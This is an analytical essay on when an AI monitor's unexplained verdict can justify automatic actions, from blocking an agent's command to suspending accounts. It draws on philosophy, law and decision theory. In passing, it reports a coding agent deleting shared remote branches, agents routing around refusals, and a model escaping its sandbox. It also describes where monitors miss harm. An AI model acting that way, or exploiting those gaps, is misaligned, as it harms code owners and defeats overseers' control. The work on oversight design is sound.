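# When an AI monitor's unexplained verdict can justify automatic action

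## Monitors, unexplained verdicts and the actions they trigger

An AI monitor is an automated system that checks another AI system, or a person's use of one, for problems. Developers attach monitors to chatbots, user accounts and agents, which are language models that run commands on a computer to finish a task. A monitor's judgement on one case is its verdict. Often the verdict triggers an action immediately, without human review or a reason that anyone could examine. Whether that is acceptable depends a good deal on what the action is and whom it affects.

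In one case, which the AI company Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work on the same code, and teams keep shared ones on a remote server. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how such a command is handled in auto mode, a setting in which a classifier approves or refuses commands in the user's place. The classifier first emits a single token (the unit of text a language model produces at each step), a yes to block the command or a no to allow it. Here it emits a yes, so it goes over the case again, this time writing out its reasoning. If it still finds the command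 dangerous, the command does not run.

When the monitor refuses a command, the agent looks for another way. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the refusal in most sessions includes only the name of the rule that the command matched, with no written explanation. Such verdicts are now routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and the company has since extended this to every plan.

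### Three kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor is a classifier that outputs one token or one score. Auto mode's quick filter is a general language model working from a long written prompt, while other developers train dedicated guard models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that Meta's Llama Guard 4 also names the category of the violation, and that Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. A reviewer checking such a verdict has the input text, the label and perhaps the written rules, but nothing that shows how the monitor got from the text to the label. If the command deletes branches and a rule forbids destructive actions, the reviewer can only guess that this is why the monitor flagged it.

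A probe works on the model's internals instead of its text. As a language model processes a prompt, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, the activations. Engineers record these for examples that they know to be harmful or harmless, and fit a small classifier to tell the two apart. In the plainest version, the linear probe, training produces one weight for each place in the list. The probe multiplies the activations **x** of every token by the weights **w**, adds up the products, and averages over the *n* tokens:

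score = (**w·x**₁ + **w·x**₂ + … + **w·x**ₙ) / *n*

If the score passes a set level, the operator's system can intervene. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes of this kind designed to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. This work at Google DeepMind has informed probes now running in the public versions of Gemini. The attraction is that probes add little computation, since the model has to compute the activations anyway.

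A probe outputs a single number. An engineer can store the activations too, but a reviewer can learn very little from a long list of unlabelled numbers. MultiMax, one of the designs that Kramár and colleagues tested, keeps only the highest-scoring tokens, so an engineer could at least trace a score to particular words, but still wouldn't know why those words scored high.

A high probe score does not prove that a model has a hidden motive. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) argues that the text a model takes in determines its activations, so for someone who has all of that text, the activations add no information about whether harm will follow. Formally, *I(Y; A | O) = 0*, where *Y* is the outcome, *A* is the activations and *O* is everything observable. A probe can still be useful, because it may find with little computation a pattern that other methods find with difficulty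 or not at all.

A reasoning monitor is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. OpenAI uses one in its coding agent, Codex, which works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. When Codex wants to do something outside the sandbox, such as reach a blocked network address, a second agent can review the request. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer sees a shortened transcript and the exact request, can run read-only checks, and returns a rationale with its decision. A person can then check the rationale against the transcript. Developers also ask for written reasoning because it may improve the verdict. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites a 2023 finding by Chiang and Lee that a language model judges worse when forced to give only a score than when it reasons first.

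Many deployed systems combine these types, and how they do so determines which verdicts come with written reasoning. Kramár and colleagues use the probe alone for cases with very high or very low scores and pass the uncertain ones in between to a language model, so the verdicts based on the most extreme scores have no explanation. Auto mode writes out reasoning only for commands that its quick filter has flagged. If the filter misses a dangerous command, anyone who investigates the damage afterwards will have only the filter's unexplained "no" to work from.

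### What makes a verdict unexplained

The plainest case is a verdict with no stated reason. A user of Claude Code may find only the line "Blocked by classifier" under a refused command, as Anthropic's configuration guide shows. More often the line names a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", and the user can look up that rule's full wording. This is better than nothing, and often enough to fix the problem. It still does not tell the user what in the command matched the rule. (Claude Code also refuses commands when the classifier returns no usable answer at all. Those refusals have no verdict behind them, explained or otherwise, and Claude Code marks them with a different message.)

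A verdict can also come with a reason that may not be the real one. Suppose a reviewer agent refuses an upload and writes that the file contains a password. The file does contain one, but the reviewer would have refused the upload anyway because the web address was unfamiliar. Researchers call a reason faithful when it matches what produced the verdict, and they have ways of testing for this. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's reviewer approves ordinary requests and how often it catches staged dangerous ones, but it reports no test of whether the reviewer's rationales are faithful. According to OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. This shows that the rationale helps the agent carry on, but a plausible, wrong reason could do that too.

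A monitor's reason may also be impossible to check against the record. For example, a monitor might end a session because "the file contained customer records", when the only copy of the file is on a temporary machine that disappears with the session. The reason may accurately report why the monitor acted, but neither the user nor the operator can establish whether it was correct. The practical remedy is to keep the material. Codex stores its review transcripts on the user's computer by default, and Claude Code lists recently refused commands so that the user can read them.

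The monitor's view of the record can be incomplete too. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and the results of its commands from the input to auto mode's classifier, so that neither a persuasive agent nor a hostile web page can influence its verdict. As a result, if an agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up, though a person with the full transcript could.

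### From a warning to a withdrawn model

An oversight action is anything done in response to a monitor's verdict. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people monitoring a system and intervening when they see a risk. When a monitor acts alone, software does both the monitoring and the intervening. The list below orders the usual actions from mildest to harshest.

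1. Warn. When a web page or file seems to contain instructions planted to hijack the agent, a probe in Claude Code adds a warning to what the agent reads, and the agent carries on. A false warning costs the task a little caution. Companies also send warnings to users, who bear those themselves.
2. Block one action. The agent has to find another route, and the user may have to wait or answer a question. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use that Trębacz and colleagues give, the reviewer looked at 720 of 10,000 actions and refused 7. In 4 of those the agent found a safer path, and in 3 it stopped and asked the user.
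3. Pause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a whole run of actions, can pause the session and alerts the user, who may resume it after a false alarm. The task stands still until somebody looks, so the user pays in time and attention.
4. End the session or the current stretch of work. Codex aborts its current turn after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 within the last 50 reviews. The user loses unfinished work and has to start that part again.
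5. Suspend a person's account. The account holder bears this, along with anyone who depends on their work.
6. Withdraw a model. Everyone who uses the model bears this, including people whom no monitor ever flagged.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It uses specially prompted or fine-tuned Claude models for detection and enforcement, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The published total does not show how many bans were automatic, because it combines those a classifier decided alone with those a staff member approved.

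Neither of two model withdrawals in 2026 resulted from a monitor's verdict alone. OpenAI staff paused internal access to a long-running model after studying several incidents, including one in which the model broke out of its sandbox to post results on a public website. Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reported that Anthropic halted access to a powerful model in June because the US government had banned non-US users from the company's most advanced models.

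It is more useful to separate actions that burden only a machine's task from actions that burden a person. One test is who has to fix things after a false alarm. If the agent can do it, by retrying or taking a safer route, the burden falls on the task. Anthropic makes this argument for auto mode, where a mistaken block usually leads to a single retry. If a person has to notice the mistake, dispute it and wait for an answer, the burden falls on that person. Suspending an account always burdens a person. A pause can be either kind, since it matters little when the user is at the keyboard but loses a night's work when it stops an unattended run at midnight.

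### The error measures

As a made-up example, suppose a monitor scores 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and flags every action that scores above a threshold its operator chose.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 2%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it does not flag, here 4 of 20, or 20%. Recall is one minus the miss rate, so 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 16 of 65, or about 25%.

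This monitor wrongly flags only one harmless action in twenty, yet three in four of its flags are wrong because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones. If only 2 actions in 1,000 were harmful and the monitor worked exactly as well, precision would drop to about 3%. Precision is the figure that matters to a person whose account the monitor has flagged, and nobody can work it out from the false positive rate without the base rate.

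Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate. A monitor that emits only yes or no has no visible threshold, but the wording of its prompt can also shift this balance. For example, Anthropic tells auto mode's quick filter to err on the side of blocking. In its own tests of the full system, Anthropic measured a 0.4% false positive rate and a 17% miss rate on real dangerous actions.

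AUROC describes a monitor's ranking before anyone has picked a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ Pr(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻)

where *S*⁺ is the score of the harmful case and *S*⁻ that of the harmless one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A high value can hide a useless alarm. Take the same 1,000 actions and imagine that 60 harmless ones score higher than everything else, then come the 20 harmful ones, then the other 920 harmless ones. Each harmful action outranks 920 of the 980 harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.94. But an operator who will accept a false positive rate of no more than 5% can afford 49 false alarms. The threshold then has to sit somewhere among those top 60, and the monitor catches nothing.

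Gao tested whether a probe could predict when an agent would obey hostile instructions planted in material it read. The agent attempted each case ten times, and the probe made a prediction for each attempt. The probe's AUROC across individual attempts was 0.922, but with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Gao treats the result as provisional because the plan had called for at least 40 such cases.

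A monitor is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often actions are actually harmful, so that about 80% of the actions it scores at 80% are harmful. A monitor can rank actions well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every score of a well-calibrated monitor would leave its ranking and AUROC unchanged, but actions that are harmful about 80% of the time would now be scored at 40%. Gao instead uses "calibration" to mean choosing a threshold on a separate set of cases.

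## Whether a record of accuracy can take the place of reasons

Anthropic publishes error rates for auto mode, so a user can find out roughly how often the classifier gets things wrong. That doesn't settle whether a good record entitles anyone to act on a verdict that nobody can explain. Philosophers and doctors have argued about this for years, mostly over medical software. Applied to monitors, the argument in favour runs as follows:

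1. If a process is reliable for a certain kind of case, anyone who knows this is justified in acting on its output in a case of that kind.
2. Testing can show that a process is reliable even if nobody knows how it works.
3. Testing has shown that this monitor is reliable for this kind of case.
4. So the operator is justified in acting on this monitor's verdict, with or without a reason.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Whether testing has shown a given monitor to be reliable is an empirical question. The philosophical dispute is about whether tests alone can establish reliability and whether reliability is enough to justify acting.

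### Trusting a process that nobody understands

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend the claim about testing. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses in a way no human can follow. Medical staff may still believe that a given dose is right, they argue, because a reliable system produced it. They call this view computational reliabilism and take its definition from earlier work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations. As an inequality:

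Pr(next results trustworthy | a reliable process produced the earlier ones) > Pr(next results trustworthy | an unreliable process produced the earlier ones by luck)

Four kinds of evidence can show that a process is reliable. Developers can compare its output with known answers and experimental data, check whether a result is just an artefact of how they built the model, look at its history of successes and failures, and ask experts to judge it. None of this requires understanding the model's internals. For a monitor, the equivalents would be staged attacks, reworded versions of the same attack, incident logs and the opinion of security engineers.

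The inequality is a weak condition because it only compares a reliable process with a lucky one. The made-up monitor that scored 1,000 actions would easily satisfy it, although three in four of its flags are wrong. "Reliable" in the argument therefore has to mean reliable enough for the action in question, and the definition doesn't set that threshold.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations would do better. If a developer adds a second program to display which features led to a verdict, somebody has to show that it describes the first program correctly, and the second program may be just as opaque. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent here, because elsewhere in the same paper they call transparency necessary for establishing reliability. The worry about the second program still holds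 despite that inconsistency, and it applies equally to a monitor's written rationale.

The best-known comparison is with medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Some treatments backed by a convincing theory did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. When causes are poorly understood, trial results can be a better guide than an explanation. By the same logic, an operator who chooses a monitor for its articulate rationales over one that catches more attacks may be repeating the surgeons' mistake of relying on a convincing explanation.

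Aspirin is an imperfect comparison. Véliz and colleagues note that it works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new information. The world can change too. They imagine an algorithm that correctly learns to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory shuts down five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may start to overdiagnose people from that area, some of whom then have unnecessary surgery. Nobody could detect this from its old test results. Unlike aspirin, monitors also have to work against people who try to evade them. Finally, patients who take aspirin accept the side effects for the sake of their own health, but someone who loses an account to a false alarm is harmed by a system meant to protect other people.

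### From believing a verdict to acting on it

Durán and Jongsma themselves deny that reliability alone justifies action. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Doctors who all believe the prediction and put safety first would still disagree about what to do. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Durán and Jongsma call a justified belief in the algorithm's result "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on it.

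So reliability justifies action only if somebody has also weighed what the action will do if the verdict is right and if it is wrong. Durán and Jongsma want a doctor to do that weighing for each patient. An operator could do it once, in advance, for a whole class of actions. This seems adequate for refused commands, where a mistake nearly always means just a retry. It is much less convincing for account suspensions, because the same ban may inconvenience one person and make another lose a client, and no score includes that difference.

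Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, accept that a randomised trial can show a system's benefit without any account of its inner workings. But a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis tests the model together with the doctors who correct it, so it doesn't show that the model would be beneficial on its own. Similarly, if a monitor built up its record while staff checked every flag, that record is evidence for the monitor and staff working together. Blackman, in a 2025 review of the medical debate, similarly found the case against black boxes that act autonomously compelling, but not the case against all unexplainable medical AI.

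### Whether an interpretable monitor would do as well

Computational reliabilism concerns whether an opaque system is good enough, but Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, asks why anyone should accept one when a transparent system might be just as accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. An algorithm called CORELS produced a replacement model with three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. On data from Broward County in Florida, this model and COMPAS had similar error rates.

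Complexity also causes mistakes. Rudin supposes that clerks mistype 1% of the entries on COMPAS forms. Each form has 130 entries, so the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

Rudin suggests a possible rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Durán and Jongsma object that insisting on interpretable algorithms may defeat the purpose of having AI. Rudin, however, says she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box.

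That disagreement is about facts, which differ by type of data. Rudin's evidence is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as ages and counts of past offences. A monitor of coding agents has to process commands, files and long conversations, which a short list of rules can't interpret. A linear probe is a weighted sum, the simple form Rudin favours, but the numbers it adds up mean nothing to a human reader. So her objection applies to particular decisions but doesn't rule out opaque monitors in general. If the aim is to stop agents deleting shared branches, one line of configuration might be enough, and anyone could check it. Account decisions often depend on things that can be counted, such as the number of refused requests in a week. An operator who wants an opaque monitor to suspend accounts could at least publish how a plain rule list performs on the same cases.

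Rudin raises another problem that accuracy doesn't solve. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to add that themselves, but a judge who doesn't know what went into the score can't tell what to add. Similarly, if the user of a suspended account explains that they were testing their own company's security, the reviewer can't tell whether the monitor's score already reflects this.

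### The gatecrashers

Even a very accurate process may produce the wrong sort of evidence for a penalty. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen illustrated the problem in 1977 with a hypothetical rodeo. The organisers count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 of them paid. There are no tickets and no witnesses. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. The chance that he didn't pay is 50.1%, and a civil court normally asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not. Yet most people feel that the organisers should lose. They are still uncomfortable with holding him liable if 900 people didn't pay, which raises the chance to 90%.

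Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the case lacks evidence with a causal connection to what this man did. A witness who saw him climb the fence testifies because he climbed it, whereas the head count would be the same whoever he was. In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher made the point in terms of sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the accusation been false. They argued that this matters in practice because the threat of a fine gives a spectator no reason to pay if a court will fine him whether or not he pays.

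The usual error measures make the comparison with monitors exact. Evidence changes the odds of guilt like this:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

At the rodeo, the evidence against the man is that he was in the seats. All the gatecrashers were there, and so were all the people who paid, so recall and the false positive rate are both 100%, their ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 501 to 499. The made-up monitor has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, a ratio of 16, so its flag raises odds of 1 to 49 to 16 to 49, a probability of about 25%. That flag is evidence about the person's own conduct, but the person is still probably innocent. A penalty needs both a high probability of guilt and evidence that depends on what the person did, and either requirement can be met without the other.

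An unexplained verdict can hide a failure of the second requirement. Suppose a monitor gives one account a high score because its owner asked five times for working malware, and gives another the same score because the account is new, the owner paid with a prepaid card, and many banned users live in the same region. The monitor would flag an innocent person with those features whatever they typed. A monitor with excellent overall accuracy might still produce both scores.

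Mukundan and colleagues describe an employer who uses a model that accurately predicts how long employees stay in a job, and who treats a low forecast as proof that an applicant lacks diligence. The employer is judging the applicant's diligence from a pattern among other people, and accuracy in predicting who stays can't support that judgement. The researchers ask institutions to justify their interpretation of a score as well as its success rate. This is a pressing question for monitors, because a model trained on past bans learns what earlier reviewers banned, which may not have been misuse.

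Even without an explanation or access to the monitor's mechanism, an operator can test whether a flag depends on the requests or on details of the account. The operator can keep the account's age, region and payment method fixed, replace the harmful requests with harmless ones, and see whether the flag disappears. The operator can also measure the false positive rate separately among new accounts with prepaid cards. Better testing should therefore come before a demand for reasons, though a company that reports only one overall error rate has not settled the question.

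### What a person needs in order to plan and object

Some people think a person is owed reasons even when the verdict is right. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts from a case in Washington, D.C. In 2009 the city brought in a model to rate its teachers, and schools used the ratings when deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers couldn't find anyone who could explain it. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

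Vredenburgh bases the right on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need a say in the rules that govern them, advance knowledge of those rules so that they can adjust what they do, and a way to get mistakes corrected afterwards. On the account of rights she adopts, an interest supports a right if it is weighty and under threat, the proposed protection is necessary, and the burden of providing it is tolerable to everyone. She limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. These can include private companies, and one of her examples is platforms that automatically remove workers whose ratings drop too low.

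An account with an AI company is a borderline case. A hobbyist can switch to a competitor in an afternoon, but a freelancer whose tools, files and client work all depend on one account has much less choice. Vredenburgh's argument becomes stronger as more people are in the freelancer's position.

Other philosophers reject a right to an explanation, or most versions of it. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging such systems by their outcomes. *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions.

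Taylor's proposal is a good way to judge a policy, but it offers little to the individual. A company could truthfully tell a wrongly banned user that 99% of its bans are correct, and the user still wouldn't know what to dispute. Mukundan and colleagues add that the institution should carry the burden of proof, because a person can hardly disprove a trait that nobody has defined.

Vredenburgh asks for explanations in terms of rules. An account holder who knows which rule they supposedly broke, and which messages supposedly broke it, has much of what they need for self-advocacy. Staff could provide both without understanding the monitor, by reading the record, finding the breach and citing it as the reason for the ban. Vredenburgh's complaint is hardest to answer when nobody can find a breach in the record, because the operator then has only the score to justify the ban.

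Explaining a monitor's verdict can help attackers evade it, a risk that explanations don't carry in schools. Rudin dismisses the worry that people will game a transparent system, arguing that if a credit score measures the right things, people who try to raise it will become better borrowers. But an attacker who learns which phrase set off a monitor will rephrase the request without becoming a better user. That is a fair reason to withhold the exact trigger, but a poor one to withhold the rule.

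### Human judges are opaque too

Defenders of opaque systems often reply that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. Durán and Jongsma report that Zerilli and colleagues deny both that human decisions are open to effective inspection and that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers. Doctors also use MRI scanners they can't fully explain, and are still held responsible for the results. A moderator who bans someone may give a reason that occurred to him only afterwards. If his employer accepts that, the argument goes, it should accept a monitor with a better record.

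Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard, arguing that in some situations algorithms should meet higher standards of transparency than people do. Several differences between human moderators and monitors support them. A wronged user can give a moderator a new fact and ask whether it changes the decision. A monitor also repeats the same mistake on every account it covers, while a hundred moderators would make different mistakes. And when much depends on one person's judgement, institutions usually ask for written reasons and allow appeals, so equal treatment would mean giving monitors the same safeguards.

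Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish between uses of equally opaque systems by what happens after the verdict. In their example, an opaque system wrongly identifies an unarmed person as a threat. If it only alerts security staff, someone checks the footage, sees that there is no weapon, and nothing more happens. If the same system controls an autonomous weapon, the error may kill the person. Wood and Rebera argue that people of good judgement can use opaque systems responsibly. This argument defends opaque systems under human control but gives little support to one that acts alone.

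Monitors have the advantage of being easier to test than human moderators. An operator can run a monitor on ten thousand old cases overnight, change one detail and run it again, which nobody can do with a moderator. The argument that human judgment is also opaque works best as a reason to test both.

### The drug dog

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled on a detector that can't give reasons, a drug-sniffing dog. William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer, stopped Clayton Harris's truck over an expired licence plate. Harris was shaking and refused to allow a search. Wheetley led his dog, Aldo, around the truck, and Aldo alerted at the driver's door. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the drugs that Aldo could detect, but he did find 200 pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped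 him again. Aldo alerted at the same door, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

Police need probable cause for such a search, which the Court describes as a "fair probability" of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. Florida's highest court held that a dog's training and certification could never establish this on their own, and that prosecutors also had to produce records of the dog's performance in the field, including how often it had alerted when there were no drugs. Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to an arrest.

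The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Justice Kagan wrote that field records are often misleading. If a dog misses drugs in a car, nobody searches the car, so the miss goes unnoticed. If the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, it may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. In a controlled test, the people who set it up know where the drugs are. Aldo had completed a 120-hour course and, with Wheetley, a 40-hour refresher. The two also trained for four hours every week, with drugs hidden in some places and none in others. A court may presume that an alert from such a dog justifies a search, but the defendant must be able to challenge this, for example by arguing that the tests were too easy, that the handler cued the dog, or that the team was working in unfamiliar conditions.

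Much of the Court's reasoning also applies to AI monitors. The Court accepted that tests can establish reliability without an explanation. Field records have the same limits here: when a monitor blocks a command, nobody finds out what the command would have done, and misses may go unnoticed. An operator therefore needs test cases with known answers. Those tests can be challenged on similar grounds, since a test may be too easy, the person running it may give the answer away, and a monitor trained on one company's code may be used on another's.

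But an alert only permits a search. The officer looks inside the truck, and what he finds decides what happens next. Prosecutors charged Harris over the ingredients, and Aldo's alert would not have convicted him of anything. The equivalent for a monitor is a flag that leads somebody to open the record. *Harris* gives no support to a system that goes straight from the alert to the penalty. (It also interprets a constitutional limit on police searches, so it doesn't govern what a private company does with its users.)

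The testing record in the case was thin by the standards of machine learning. Aldo's logs showed that he always found the hidden drugs, which measures recall, but the opinion cites no figure for how often he alerted where there were none. That may be tolerable when an officer is dealing with one nervous driver and has other signs to go on. A monitor that scans every action on a service starts without any such grounds for suspicion, so nobody could tell how many of its flags were right without knowing how often it flags harmless actions.

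The Court also relied on the incentives of the police, who waste time and run risks when a dog is wrong. A company loses much less from a wrongful ban than the banned person does. Aldo's certificate, though out of date, came from an outside company, whereas the accuracy figures that users see for AI monitors mostly come from the developers. In a brief filed in the case, EPIC, a privacy organisation, stressed the need for background research and national standards to establish the reliability of future investigative techniques.

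The reason for distrusting field records is weaker for software. Police can't search every car that a dog ignores, but an operator that keeps logs can have someone read a random sample of the actions its monitor allowed. The operator therefore has less excuse for not knowing the monitor's error rate than Wheetley had for not knowing his dog's.

### When only the agent's task is at stake

If the monitor only refuses an agent's command and the agent takes another route, the gatecrasher problem mostly disappears, because a refusal punishes nobody. The rodeo's organisers couldn't fairly fine a random spectator on the basis of a head count, but no one would mind if they installed a turnstile because of it. Vredenburgh's argument also barely applies, since it concerns people's chances in life and their ability to hold powerful institutions to account. The user still benefits from knowing which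 rule applied, mainly because it saves time.

Tests must still match the kind of case the monitor will judge. A monitor with an excellent record on commands that delete files may be useless on commands that send data out, and a wrong verdict looks the same as a right one until something breaks. Rudin's objection also still holds, at least as a question of engineering. She cites a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, a label for the type of machine. A developer who can't see why a monitor flags things may miss a shortcut like that for months, and tests won't expose it if the same shortcut works on the test set.

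A monitor that can block commands also gives an unexplained verdict when it allows one. If that verdict is wrong, the harm falls on whoever owned the affected branch or data, who may never have used the agent. By Anthropic's own measurement, auto mode misses 17% of real dangerous actions. A false alarm does little harm, so there is a strong case for letting a monitor block commands without giving reasons. The case for letting its approval replace a person's is weaker and depends on how much damage the approved command could do.

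## Matching the action to the cost of being wrong

How strong the evidence should be before software acts on a monitor's verdict depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suspending an account requires stronger evidence than refusing a command, and decision theory has a simple rule for calculating how much stronger.

### The cost-threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability that a case is harmful. Acting on a harmless case costs C_false, and failing to act on a harmful one costs C_miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

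cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × C_false

cost of not acting = *p* × C_miss

Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × C_false is less than *p* × C_miss. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a missed harm does 200 units of damage, wrongly blocking a command does 1, and wrongly suspending an account does 50. Blocking is then justified when the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + 200), or about 0.5%. Suspending the account requires a probability above 50/(50 + 200), or 20%.

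So it can be right to block a command that is almost certainly harmless. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. In his figures, the bank loses the whole amount of any fraud it approves and earns 2% on a legitimate payment. Refusing a good customer costs it $20 in annoyance, and stopping a fraud is worth $20. The bank should then refuse a $50 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 23%, but a $5,000 payment when it is above about 2%. Commands also differ in how much damage they can do, so the threshold for blocking the deletion of a customer database should be lower than for a scratch file.

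A monitor that outputs only yes or no doesn't give a probability for each case, so its precision has to be used as the estimate of *p*. The made-up monitor from earlier had a precision of about 25%, which is above the thresholds for both a block and a suspension. With the lower base rate, its precision was about 3%, which still justifies a block but not a suspension.

The rule applies to approvals too. That monitor missed 4 harmful actions among the 935 it didn't flag, so an unflagged action has a 0.43% chance of being harmful, just under the 0.5% threshold for blocking. If a missed harm cost 300 units instead of 200, the threshold would drop to 0.33%, and the operator would do better to block everything. Blocking all 1,000 actions would cost 980 units, while relying on the monitor would cost 1,249 (49 for false alarms and 1,200 for misses).

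Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) encountered this with real models in *When Policies Change Probabilities*. They had four AI code reviewers estimate the chance that a patch, a proposed change to a program, would fail its tests. Half the patches failed. The researchers combined each estimate with a second model's score and applied the cost rule in ordinary code. When both mistakes were weighted equally, the system accepted 58% to 68% of the patches, depending on the reviewer. When approving a bad patch was weighted ten times as heavily as rejecting a good one, the system rejected every patch, because the estimates were too inaccurate to support any approval at that weighting.

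### What the rule takes for granted

The rule assumes that *p* is calibrated. If only 10% of the cases that a monitor scores at 20% are really harmful, the operator will suspend people at half the probability of harm that the rule requires.

Telling a model about the costs can distort its estimate of the chance of failure. Kudum and colleagues gave the reviewers the same patches and evidence twice, once with equal costs and once with 10:1 costs, changing only the lines that stated the costs and the resulting threshold. The reported probabilities changed by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, though for one reviewer this may have been ordinary variation between runs. Three of the four reviewers reported lower chances of failure, on average, when the prompt assigned failures a higher cost. With the 10:1 prompt, all four made worse decisions than rejecting every patch would have. Every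 reviewer's losses fell when the researchers took the estimates from the equal-cost prompt and applied the 10:1 rule in code.

An operator should therefore ask the monitor only for a probability, and weigh the harm of each kind of error afterwards. Auto mode's quick filter is instead prompted to err on the side of blocking. That may catch more dangerous commands, but nobody can tell from the instruction how much worse the filter considers missing a dangerous command than blocking a safe one.

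The rule also assumes that the action prevents the harm. If a suspended attacker soon opens another account and the suspension prevents only a quarter of the harm, the benefit of acting drops from 200 units to 50, and the threshold for suspending rises from 20% to 50%.

Finally, somebody has to state both costs and measure them from the same baseline. Elkan criticises the cost table in a well-known set of German loan data because it assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same money after either refusal. An operator would make a similar mistake by counting staff time as a cost of false alarms but not of correct flags, which also take staff time.

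If one of the costs is missing, the threshold can't be calculated. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tests whether small language models recognize this. In one case, a model had to decide whether to offer academic support to a student who might drop out. The researchers replaced the cost of unnecessary support with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The right answer was to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. An operator who has never estimated the cost of a wrongful suspension also can't calculate a threshold for suspending.

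The calculation also works in reverse: acting above a threshold *t* implies that the ratio of C_miss to C_false is (1 − *t*)/*t*. Suspending people at a 5% threshold treats a missed harm as 19 times as bad as a wrongful suspension, whether or not anyone chose that number. Because 19 is a ratio, a critic can dispute it without first agreeing on a unit for measuring harm.

### Who pays, and whether anyone can undo it

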